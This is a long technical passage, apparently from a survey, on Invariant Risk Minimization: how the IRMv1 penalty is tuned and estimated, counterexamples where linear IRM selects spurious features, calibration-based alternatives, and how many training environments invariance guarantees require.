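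Example 1 is a harder case because its two ellipses touch at (1, 0) without crossing. A small weight b on X2 therefore adds only about 0.2b⁴ to the penalty if the weight on X1 adjusts to match. Even λ = 100,000 leaves a weight of about 0.07 on X2. If an intervention then sets X2 to a million, the prediction is off by about 70,000. That is much smaller than ERM's error of more than 900,000, but the worst-case risk is still unbounded for every finite λ.

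The path from ERM to the invariant solution need not be smooth either. Wang and colleagues found that, as λ increased, IRM's use of the shortcut could fall and then rise again, or drop abruptly. For a single feature in a single environment, the penalty is zero when the feature's weight is either zero or the best one for that environment, and it rises and then falls between those two weights. In a version of the two-bit model that uses only the color, the summed penalty also rises from zero and then falls to a local minimum at a color weight of about 0.69. Gradient descent on the penalty can stop there, although the penalty is lower at a weight of zero.

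These calculations explain why people use penalty weights in the thousands or higher. The example code in *Invariant Risk Minimization* multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the loss. Dropping the factor of ½ from the squared error doubles the risk and quadruples the penalty, so the threshold of 87 falls to about 44. Recording a target in centimeters instead of meters multiplies the risk by 10⁴ and the penalty by 10⁸.

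Making λ as large as possible can also fail, because samples never match the underlying distributions exactly and a small mismatch can destroy the invariant solution. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments with α = 0.25 and changed that flipping rate slightly, to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, as random sampling might. The three ellipses then meet only at the origin, so linear IRM selects the predictor that is always zero. A moderate λ tolerates the mismatch, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one.

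Too strong a penalty can also hurt models trained on real text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained text classifiers on data in which actors' names were a misleading cue. Raising λ from 10 to 100 cut a measure of the models' sensitivity to the names from 0.146 to 0.049, but accuracy on out-of-distribution data fell from 74.5% to 70.4%. At the strongest setting, the names pushed predictions for positive examples in the opposite direction from before, so the model had not learned to ignore them.

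### One training step

Networks are trained on small random batches, which makes the penalty harder to estimate. The square of a batch's average derivative exceeds the true square, on average, by the variance of the individual derivatives divided by the batch size. In the two-bit model, the derivative for one example under the invariant predictor is −0.25 with probability 0.75 and +0.75 with probability 0.25, so its average is zero and its variance is 0.1875. Batches of 100 examples would therefore give an average penalty of about 0.0019 for a predictor whose true penalty is zero. This is slightly more than the true penalty of the ERM predictor in either environment. At λ = 10,000, the error would add about 19 to the objective for each environment, which a model could avoid by predicting zero for everything.

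Arjovsky and colleagues remove the bias by using two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying their average derivatives. The errors in the two averages are independent, so the expected value of the product is the true square. Their code obtains the two batches by shuffling the examples and taking those in even and odd positions. A training step then runs as follows:

```
set w = 1
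for each training environment e:
    draw a random batch and split it into halves A and B
    compute f = Φ(x) for every example
    risk[e]    = average of loss(w·f, y) over the whole batch
    g_A        = derivative of the average loss over A with respect to w
    g_B        = derivative of the average loss over B with respect to w
    penalty[e] = g_A · g_B
objective = sum of risk[e] + λ · sum of penalty[e]
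change the parameters of Φ to reduce the objective; leave w at 1
```

The estimate is correct only on average over many batches, so a single one can be negative even though a true square cannot. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) looks for directions that represent concepts inside language models, and its IRM baseline still uses this estimator, splitting each environment's examples into even and odd positions in the same way.

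The last line of the procedure requires differentiating twice, because the penalty is already a derivative with respect to w and the update depends on how that derivative changes with the parameters of Φ. Automatic differentiation software normally discards the intermediate results after computing a derivative, so the programmer has to set an option to keep them. In PyTorch, the library that Arjovsky and colleagues use, the option is `create_graph=True`. If the loss is known, the programmer can avoid the double differentiation by coding the formula for the first derivative directly. For half the squared error, g_A is the average of f² − fy over half A, which the software can differentiate like any other function of the outputs.

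### The original result on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST with a small fully connected network. As a reference, they also trained a network with ERM on grayscale versions of the images, so it could not use color. The table gives average accuracies and standard deviations over ten runs, along with two theoretical values for comparison.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
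|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relies mainly on color, as in the two-bit model. IRM closes about nine tenths of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the grayscale network, although its training doesn't specify that color is the misleading feature. Its accuracy is still about four points lower at test than in training, which suggests that it still depends somewhat on color. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the different environments lay closer together for IRM than for ERM but separated at extreme outputs. They suspected that this was because few examples had such outputs.

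The settings used to get the result support the arithmetic on λ. *Fishr* (2021) lists a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied after 190 training steps with a weaker penalty. It also lists a batch size of 25,000 images. Each batch contained all the training images from one environment, which keeps the noise in the penalty low. But *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) found that small batches consistently gave IRM methods better accuracy on this task.

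Those settings came from a random search over 50 trials. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues kept the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a nearly invariant predictor, but someone without test data might not have found the settings that produce it. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with squared loss and random settings from the same ranges. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero.

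## What the linear penalty lets through

The IRMv1 penalty checks only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would lower the risk. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that this test is weaker than the full constraint. A predictor that is always zero has zero penalty on any data, but they expected the risk term to rule it out. They left open whether some non-invariant predictor could have both zero penalty and low risk. Kamath and colleagues found one in the two-bit model, where the only inputs are a digit bit and a color bit.

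Every invariant predictor passes the linear test, since no change to w can lower its risk in any environment. But some predictors that are not invariant also pass, and linear IRM will select one of them if it has the lowest training risk among those that pass.

### A case where linear IRM does worse than ERM

In the example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time (α = 0.1). The color disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is the more reliable cue in both. With squared error, the three methods give these predictors:

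| X1 (digit) | X2 (color) | ERM | IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.9375 | 0.8 | 0.9557 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.4464 | 0.8 | 0.2943 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.4464 | −0.8 | −0.2943 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.9375 | −0.8 | −0.9557 |

Full IRM ignores the color. ERM gives it a weight of about 0.25, and linear IRM raises that weight to 0.33. The losses (half the squared error) are as follows:

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
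|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| IRM | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Linear IRM | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues give ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the predictor they list has a loss of 0.30 at β = 0.9 and 0.28 at β = 0.8. With either figure, linear IRM does worse than ERM in the test environment. It also does slightly worse in both training environments.

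Tuning λ doesn't help. The unwanted predictor and the invariant one both have zero penalty, but the unwanted one has lower risk in both training environments, so it achieves a lower value of the IRMv1 objective at every λ. Kamath and colleagues found that as λ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the linear IRM predictor, relying more and more on color.

The failure here affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy. All three predictors' outputs always have the same sign as the digit, so each predictor is right 90% of the time in every environment, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports a similar pattern in a network trained on a version of Colored MNIST where the digit predicts the label more reliably. IRMv1's accuracy fell only from 93% in training to 91% in testing, but its loss rose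 from 0.17 to 0.47.

### Why the unwanted predictor passes

All the predictors in the table are odd, meaning that flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction. Two numbers describe any such predictor. Let its output be a·X1 when the bits agree and b·X1 when they differ. There are four cases:

| Which bits match the label | Probability | f² − fY |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − α)(1 − β) | a² − a |
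| Neither | αβ | a² + a |
| Digit only | (1 − α)β | b² − b |
| Color only | α(1 − β) | b² + b |

For squared error, a predictor passes the linear test in an environment if E[f² − fY] = 0. Multiplying each probability by its value and adding up gives an expression of the form P + Qβ, where

P = (1 − α)(a² − a) + α(b² + b),

Q = (a − b)·[1 − (1 − 2α)(a + b)].

This is a straight line in β. If it is zero at two different values of β, then P and Q are both zero and the line is zero everywhere. A predictor that passes in two environments therefore passes in all environments of this kind. Adding more environments can only change which passing predictor has the lowest total risk. The unwanted predictor has a lower training risk than the invariant one when the average β is below about 0.288.

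Q is zero in two situations. The first is a = b, which means that the predictor ignores color. P = 0 then leaves only a = 0, the predictor that is always zero, and a = 1 − 2α, the invariant predictor. The second is

a + b = 1/(1 − 2α).

This fixes the weight on the digit, (a + b)/2, at 1/(2(1 − 2α)). Substituting it into P = 0 gives the weight on the color:

(a − b)/2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4(1 − 2α)²)).

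For α = 0.1, the weights are 0.625 and ±0.331. The positive root gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which matches the linear IRM column in the table. The negative root swaps a and b, which gives the predictor with the lower risk when color is usually wrong in training. Kamath and colleagues found these solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou then supplied the closed form. Some predictors that are not odd also pass the linear test, but none has a lower training risk in this example.

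The square root is real only if (1 − 2α)² is at least 1/2. For α below one half, that means α ≤ 1/2 − 1/(2√2), or about 0.146. At that value, the weight on color is zero and the unwanted solutions merge with the invariant one. In the original Colored MNIST setting, α = 0.25, the number under the root is −0.5, so there are no extra odd solutions and linear IRM finds the right predictor. Oddly, the method works in the motivating example because the digit predicts the label fairly poorly. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure for α below about 0.077.

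Comparing the unwanted predictor's outputs with the true averages of Y shows how it passes:

| | Output for X1 = +1 | True average at β = 0.2 | True average at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Bits differ | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is slightly overconfident when the bits agree and badly underconfident when they differ. The linear test weights each error by how common the group is and by the size of the output. At β = 0.2, the two groups contribute +0.0069 and −0.0069, and at β = 0.25, +0.018 and −0.018. The weighted errors cancel in both environments, so no single multiplier can improve the predictor. It fails the full constraint because a final predictor that could correct each output separately would do better.

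The problem also arises when the inputs aren't binary. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* derives the same four solutions for a regression task in which the label is an angle and the inputs are two other angles. Only one of the inputs has a stable relation to the label. When gradient descent minimized the penalized objective from several starting points, most runs did not reach the invariant solution.

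Kamath and colleagues also ran their experiment on Colored MNIST images with α = 0.1. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the exact solution predicts that IRMv1 does worse. IRMv1 still lost the advantage it showed at α = 0.25. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the color separately, especially when color was the stable feature and the digit was the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

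### Exact invariance on finite data

The calculations above use the exact distribution of each environment, but in practice we have only samples. On samples, even a predictor that is invariant in the population fails the full constraint. Suppose each environment in the α = 0.1 example supplies 1,000 examples, about 500 of them with X1 = +1. The population average of the label in that group is 0.8, but the sample average has a standard error of about 0.027. The sample averages from two environments will almost never be equal, so IRM applied literally would reject the digit. Kamath and colleagues conclude that a finite sample will very probably have no invariant predictors.

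For linear IRM with two environments, a small sampling error usually only moves the point where the two ellipses cross. With more environments, such an error may leave the zero predictor as the only solution, as in the three-environment case described earlier.

The full constraint can also become too easy to satisfy with images, as in the earlier example of the camera names. If every training image is different and the representation keeps them distinct, a sufficiently flexible w can memorize every label and so be optimal in each environment's sample.

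One remedy is to require only that w come within some tolerance ε of the lowest possible risk in each environment. In the α = 0.1 example with 1,000 examples per environment, exact equality is unrealistic because sampling error puts the invariant predictor's risk about 0.0004 above that of the best predictor that uses the digit alone. At β = 0.25, correcting the outputs of the unwanted predictor would lower its risk by about 0.007. A tolerance of 0.002 would therefore usually reject the unwanted predictor and keep the invariant one, although predictors with a small weight on color would pass too. Kamath and colleagues left open how to build such a tolerance into a practical training method.

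IRMv1 already allows small violations of its constraint because λ is finite. If λ stays fixed as the sample grows, the solution should approach the one IRMv1 would give on the exact distributions. Kamath and colleagues suggest that raising λ at a suitable rate with the sample size might then lead to the linear IRM solution, but that solution can be wrong.

### Stronger penalties

An obvious response is to let w do more than multiply f by a constant. In the two-bit model, one more condition is enough to rule out the unwanted predictor. If w can also add a multiple of f³, the predictor must also satisfy E[f³(f − Y)] = 0. This condition weights the two groups' errors differently from the original one, so the errors no longer cancel, and the left side is about 0.006 at β = 0.2 instead of 0.

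This works because the predictor's output has only two possible magnitudes. A network's output can take many values, so errors can cancel under any short list of tests. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* makes this argument for any fixed set of non-linear functions. Each test compares two averages over the outputs, and the distribution of outputs changes between environments, so the average label for a given output can also change even if the predictor passes every test.

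If w is a neural network, the objection from Lai and Wang applies again, because the risk is generally not convex in w, so a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that w is optimal. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), the gradient can also vanish at many meaningless saddle points, where the risk falls in some directions and rises in others. A weighted sum of fixed functions avoids this problem, but its tests are limited to the functions chosen.

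Ahuja and colleagues' IRM Games avoids the gradient test. It trains a separate final predictor for each environment, which may be non-linear, and uses their average. Training aims for an equilibrium in which no environment's risk can be lowered by changing only its own predictor. The results can be unstable. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, found that the method's confidence on Colored MNIST did not carry over reliably to the test environment. They suspected that the separate predictors overfit their own environments.

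Another approach keeps the linear test and adds a second condition. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combine IRMv1 with V-REx (Variance Risk Extrapolation), which penalizes the variance of the risks across environments. The unwanted predictor's risks are 0.151 and 0.167, while the invariant predictor's risk is 0.180 in both environments, so requiring equal risks removes the unwanted one. Chen and colleagues prove that the combination recovers exactly the invariant predictors in the two-bit model for every α. However, it adds another penalty to balance against the first two terms. Requiring equal risks also works poorly when some environments are noisier than others.

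*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reverses the condition and requires the average output for a given label to be the same in every environment. The linear version requires E[fY] to be equal across environments. In the two-bit model, this holds only if a = b, so a predictor that satisfies it ignores color. The condition is also linear in the predictor's weights. On the version of Colored MNIST with more reliable digits, this method had about the same accuracy as IRMv1 but a lower test loss (0.29 compared with 0.47). But it assumes that label proportions and the distribution of the stable features are the same in every environment. If one hospital sees more sick patients than another, even a good predictor can violate the condition.

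### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9 are positive. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring calibration in every training environment. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The model is probably using a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

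Wald and colleagues prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment satisfies the full invariance condition, with the model's output as the feature. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated in every environment by relabeling its outputs, without increasing its squared error. Calibration checks each output separately, unlike the linear test. The unwanted predictor fails this check because it outputs 0.294 where the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5.

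The CLOvE training penalty takes pairs of examples from the same environment and multiplies together the model's confidence errors on the two examples, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidence. This makes it hard for overconfidence at one confidence level to cancel underconfidence at another. In the two-bit model, only the invariant predictor and the constant one have zero penalty. However, the penalty uses confidence in whichever label the model chooses, so it treats outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 alike, and an error at one can still cancel an error at the other.

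To test the criterion, Wald and colleagues trained 100 models with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE on Colored MNIST. Average calibration error on held-out data from the training environments correlated at −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. This suggests that, at least on this task, calibration error is a better guide than the penalty for choosing among trained models.

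They also fine-tuned the top layers of existing models with CLOvE. For a model trained with ERM to detect tumor tissue, accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. For one trained to classify land use from satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. The tumor result is less certain because the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across the four training runs.

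An option that takes less computation is to keep the model fixed and adjust its outputs with an increasing function, chosen to minimize the squared error in the worst training environment. This raised the satellite model's worst-region accuracy to 37.2%, but it doesn't reliably remove a spurious feature. Applied to the unwanted two-bit predictor, it would change the outputs to 0.929 and 0.5, the correct averages for β = 0.25, and the adjusted predictions would still depend on color.

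Calibration has limitations too. It doesn't make a model informative. If the proportion of positive labels is the same in every environment, a model that always predicts that proportion is calibrated in all of them. Training therefore still needs an ordinary loss and a weight to balance it against the calibration penalty. Estimating calibration also requires enough held-out data from each environment. CLOvE as defined applies only to classification, and Wald and colleagues' guarantees against spurious features cover only linear models with unlimited data.

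Yoshida and Naganuma compared IRM methods by their calibration. On Colored MNIST, a larger λ improved IRMv1's calibration in the test environment. But on rotated digits and two image datasets, IRMv1's calibration error varied more between environments than ERM's. The average variance was 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM, although their test accuracies were similar (78.1% and 77.4%). Most of the difference came from one of the image datasets. Adding a penalty on the variance of the features reduced the average to 9.4, and IRM Games had an average of 9.2. The variance of calibration error is only a rough measure of invariance, because a model can have the same total error in two environments but be miscalibrated at different outputs in each.

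In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and Liu (2024) build on multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of examples. They extend it to groups defined by inputs and labels together, and prove that the extended criterion is equivalent to invariance. Their algorithm corrects a trained model through a series of ordinary regressions, which avoids the gradient penalty and much of the tuning it needs.

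## How many environments are needed

IRM can test for invariance only in the training environments, but users need it to hold in new ones. In Colored MNIST, two environments were enough to show that color was unreliable. But when there are many spurious features, a predictor can combine them so that their changes cancel out in every training environment. Ruling out such combinations takes more environments, and the number depends on the assumptions made about the data.

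### The original guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear data, their Theorem 9. They assume that

Y = γ·Z1 + ε,

where Z1 contains the stable features, γ their fixed weights, and ε noise that has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The noise may be correlated with the remaining features, Z2, and this correlation can change between environments. The model sees only X, a fixed linear mixture of Z1 and Z2 from which some linear map can recover Z1. Unlike the corresponding theorem for ICP, this one doesn't require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular types of intervention.

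Let X have d coordinates, and let Φ be a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent linear combinations of them. If Φ elicits an invariant predictor across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse training environments, that predictor is invariant in every environment.

The diversity condition is called "linear general position". For any vector u, define

q_e(u) = E[XXᵀ]u − E[Xε]

in each environment e. The condition is that, for every nonzero u, the vectors q_e(u) from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions. The proof then takes three steps:

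1. Let v be the learned weights on X and g the correct weights, which give γ·Z1. With squared error, the predictor is optimal in environment e only if Φq_e(v − g) = 0.
2. A matrix of rank r sends only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, so the vectors q_e(v − g) from all the environments must lie in that space.
3. If v differed from g, these vectors would span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible. So v = g.

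The required number of environments falls as the rank rises. For ten inputs it is:

| Rank of Φ | d − r + d/r | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

The theorem doesn't establish which row of the table applies. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, points out that the theorem doesn't connect the rank of Φ to the objective IRM minimizes. IRMv1 learns a single output, which guarantees only rank one. At rank one, the theorem would require 1,568 environments for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. It gives no lower bound, so it doesn't show that IRM fails with fewer.

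Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic. They tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causes of Y, ten effects of Y and only three training environments. In most of the setups, its estimates of the weights were orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. The environments differed only in a single number, so the effects of Y had few independent ways to vary.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also proves that, given enough environments, randomly chosen matrices E[XXᵀ] satisfy the diversity condition with probability one. But real environments aren't random. Even Example 1 violates the condition, because always predicting zero is invariant no matter how many values of σ² the training data include. The theorem requires environments that rule out this predictor, even though IRM's risk term already rejects it.

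It must also be shown that a predictor that is invariant in every environment has a low worst-case risk. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider the same kind of linear regression, with an upper limit on the variance of ε. The mean squared error of the rule γ·Z1 never exceeds that limit. In one of the allowed environments, the noise variance reaches the limit and Z2 is unrelated to Y, so no predictor can have an error below the limit there. The rule γ·Z1 therefore has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

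### A threshold for linear features

Rosenfeld and colleagues study classification with a model in which they can calculate what IRM selects:

- The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- The d_c stable features, z_c, are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c².
- The d_e environment-dependent features, z_e, are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². Both μ_e and σ_e² can change between environments.
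- The input is x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is a fixed function that loses no information.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* assumes unlimited data from each environment. The desired predictor uses only z_c and has the same risk in every environment. Its log-odds for y = +1 are 2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² + log(η/(1 − η)).

For linear f and Φ, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports a sharp threshold at d_e environments. With more than d_e, the desired predictor is the IRM optimum. With d_e or fewer, and linearly independent means μ_e, some representation that uses z_e also satisfies the IRM constraint and has lower risk, so the desired predictor is not the optimum.

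The construction relies on the fact that two environments can have different means and variances but the same best coefficient for a feature. If the feature is Gaussian in each class, with mean +m in one, −m in the other, and variance s² in both, its best coefficient is 2m/s², which depends only on the ratio of mean to variance.

Suppose there is one stable feature z_c with mean 0.5 and variance 1, two environment-dependent features z1 and z2, and equally common labels. In environment 1, z1 and z2 have means 1 and 0, both with variance 1. In environment 2, they have means 0 and 2, both with variance 2. On its own, each of z1 and z2 has a best coefficient of 2 in one environment and 0 in the other, so its relation to the label changes. But the sum z1 + z2 has mean 1 and variance 2 in environment 1, and mean 2 and variance 4 in environment 2, so its best coefficient is 1 in both. This coefficient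 stays the same when the representation also includes z_c, so the predictor with log-odds z_c + z1 + z2 satisfies the full IRM constraint.

The table compares its accuracy with that of two other invariant predictors. In the reversed environments, the means of z1 and z2 have the opposite sign.

| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 1 reversed | Environment 2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
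| z_c | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| z1 + z2 | 76% | 84% | 24% | 16% |
| z_c and z1 + z2 | 81% | 87% | 39% | 25% |

IRM would select the last of these, which does worse than chance when the correlations reverse. The middle row illustrates another result from Rosenfeld and colleagues, that a predictor using no stable features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the desired predictor. In their simulations, this remained possible until there were roughly d_e − d_c environments.

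In general, the construction requires a direction p such that p·μ_e is proportional to σ_e² in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation, and p has d_e coordinates, so a solution exists for up to d_e environments with linearly independent means. In the example, a third environment with means (1, 1) and variance 1 would rule out z1 + z2, because the best coefficient on z1 + z2 in that environment is 2.

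The threshold of more than d_e environments is slightly too low. The guarantee generally requires at least d_e + 2, though d_e + 1 are enough if all the variances are equal. The proof assumes that a certain ratio, calculated from the means and variances, is not the same for every environment. With exactly d_e + 1 environments whose means are in general position, the ratio is always the same, and the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose the stable feature is as before and the only environment-dependent feature has mean 1.5 and variance 1 in one environment, and mean 2 and variance 2 in the other. The feature 2z_c + z_e then has mean 2.5 and variance 5 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 6 in the second. Its best coefficient is 1 in both, and its accuracy is 87% and 89%, compared with 69% for z_c. So IRM uses the unstable feature even though there are more environments than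 unstable features.

This exception doesn't arise for every choice of means and variances. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran IRM on simulated data with three stable and six environment-dependent features. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, which failed when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, IRM did much better. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. Occasionally IRM found the invariant solution with only six environments, although a non-invariant solution had a lower objective. They suggest that the non-invariant solution is then a single point, which makes it hard for the optimizer to find.

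The number of environments needed depends on how many independent directions the means μ_e span, which may be much smaller than the number of features. If ten features always change together, so that every μ_e is a multiple of one fixed vector, three environments are typically enough instead of twelve. A user who expects hundreds of independent spurious cues but has data from only five hospitals has no such guarantee.

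### Non-linear features

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each diverse environment would also remove one degree of freedom from a non-linear representation, but they could not formulate a suitable condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the idea itself is wrong. For any number of environments, they construct a representation that looks almost perfectly invariant in training and behaves like ERM on sufficiently different data. When σ_e² = 1 in every environment, the construction is as follows:

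1. Draw a ball of radius √(t·d_e) around each training mean μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e, for some t > 1. A Gaussian point usually lies about √d_e from its mean, so with many features the balls contain nearly all the training points.
2. For points whose z_e is inside a ball, let Φ output z_c and replace z_e with zeros.
3. For all other points, let Φ output both z_c and z_e.
4. On top of Φ, use one linear predictor with the correct weights on z_c and ERM's weights on z_e.

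Inside the balls, this is exactly the desired predictor. Outside them, it is the ERM predictor. The fraction p of training points outside is at most

exp(−d_e·min(t − 1, (t − 1)²)/8).

With t = 2, the bound on p, the probability that a point falls outside the balls, is 29% for ten environment-dependent features but about 4 in a million for a hundred. Only points outside the balls contribute to the gradient, which the penalty squares, so the penalty is roughly proportional to p². Using the environment-dependent features z_e on those points lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to p. For any fixed penalty weight λ, the fall in risk can therefore outweigh the penalty when p is small enough.

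In a test environment far from all the training means and their mirror images, almost every point falls outside the balls, so the model uses ERM's weights. If those weights on z_e are reasonably predictive in every training environment, and the new mean is a large enough combination of the training means with the signs reversed, the model's error can exceed 97%.

This result shows that such solutions exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. In the hundred-feature case, a training set of 50,000 images would on average contain less than one point outside the balls. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the model should switch to z_e there, so its behavior depends on the architecture and the training procedure. The problem isn't specific to IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the same predictor as a counterexample for V-REx and other methods, since it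 agrees with the desired predictor on nearly all the training data.

The argument also requires test environments that barely overlap with the training ones. With a hundred features and t = 2, the mean of the new Gaussian must be more than 14 standard deviations from every training mean. If the test environment reversed the correlations of one training environment, its points would fall inside the ball around −μ_e, and the constructed model would correctly ignore z_e. The theorem therefore doesn't explain failures on tests like Colored MNIST, where the test images contain the same digits and colors as the training images.

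Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the space of possible environments, ERM would do just as well as IRM. This is plausible if training includes environments similar to every test environment. But covering the possible inputs is not enough for ERM. The Colored MNIST training data include every digit in both colors, and ERM still did far worse at test than IRMv1.

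But overlap doesn't protect every training objective. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study an objective that rewards compact, well-separated classes. They prove that a representation based only on an unstable feature can come arbitrarily close to the best training value and still fail almost totally at test. This can happen with any finite number of environments, even if every test input could also have occurred in training. The unstable feature only has to agree with the label nearly all the time in training and disagree nearly all the time at test.

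### Overlap and the information bottleneck

Linear regression doesn't need training and test inputs to overlap, because a line fitted to one range of inputs also applies to another. In classification, however, if the stable features separate the training classes with a gap between them, many boundaries fit equally well, and new examples may fall in the gap. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee good performance in new environments unless the stable features have the same range of possible values in training and testing.

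Even with that overlap, invariance may not be enough. In their example, the label equals a stable binary feature x1, and a second binary feature x2 usually agrees with it. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

x1 + 0.5·x2 > 0.75.

The rule classifies all four possible inputs correctly, so it is optimal in every training environment under a loss that counts errors, and adding more environments of this kind cannot rule it out. But it fails if x2 later takes a value outside its training range. For example, when x1 = 1 and x2 = −10, the left side is −4 and the rule predicts 0.

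Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, which favors representations that carry less information about the input. If x2 agrees with x1 90% of the time, the score x1 + 0.5·x2 takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits. The score x1 is just as accurate but takes two values and carries 1 bit, so the bottleneck selects the rule that ignores x2. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with IRM works when the stable features contain all of the input's information about the label, and that the combination keeps IRM's guarantees when they don't. The proofs cover linear models and, for classification, still require overlap in the stable features.

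### Fewer environments under stronger assumptions

IRM assumes only that the average label for given features is stable. If the distribution of the stable features within each class is also the same in every environment, other methods can find these features more easily. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compares the average input for each class across environments. In the linear Gaussian model, these averages can differ only because of the environment-dependent features, so the differences show which directions to remove, and d_e + 1 environments are enough to identify them all. This also works in the two-environment example where IRM fails, because the class averages there differ only through z_e.

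Having more classes in the data can reduce the number of environments needed. If the means of k classes change independently across environments, d_e/k + 1 environments are enough, with d_e/k rounded up. With d_e = 100 environment-dependent features, ten such classes reduce the requirement from 101 environments to 11. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the second class does not reduce the number because its mean is always the negative of the first class's mean.

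Variances can be even more informative. In the same linear model, if σ_e² differs between two environments, the within-class covariance of the inputs changes in exactly the directions that z_e affects. Two environments are then enough in principle, however many dimensions z_e has.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, develop a method that relies less on the exact form of the model. They allow the covariance of the environment-dependent features to be arbitrary, apart from a random perturbation in each environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and works through them in turn:

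1. Find the largest set of linear features whose second moments within each class match across the current group.
2. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat with a new group, using only the features that remain.

A combination of spurious features that happens to match in one group of environments is unlikely to match in the next. Each round shrinks the number of features by a constant factor, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. If each round halved the number of spurious features, eliminating a thousand would take about ten rounds. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still choose a purely spurious feature when there are no more environments than spurious features.

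Their guarantee assumes unlimited data per environment and a known number of stable features. They mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle. All these methods can discard a useful feature if its distribution within a class changes between environments. For instance, ill patients at one hospital may have more advanced disease than those at another, even though the same symptoms imply the same probability of illness at both.

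### Diversity and sample size

Selecting from given variables can require fewer environments than learning combinations of them. In the example with z1 and z2, a method that can form z1 + z2 is misled, but one that only selects variables would reject z1, z2 and the pair because their coefficients differ between the two environments.

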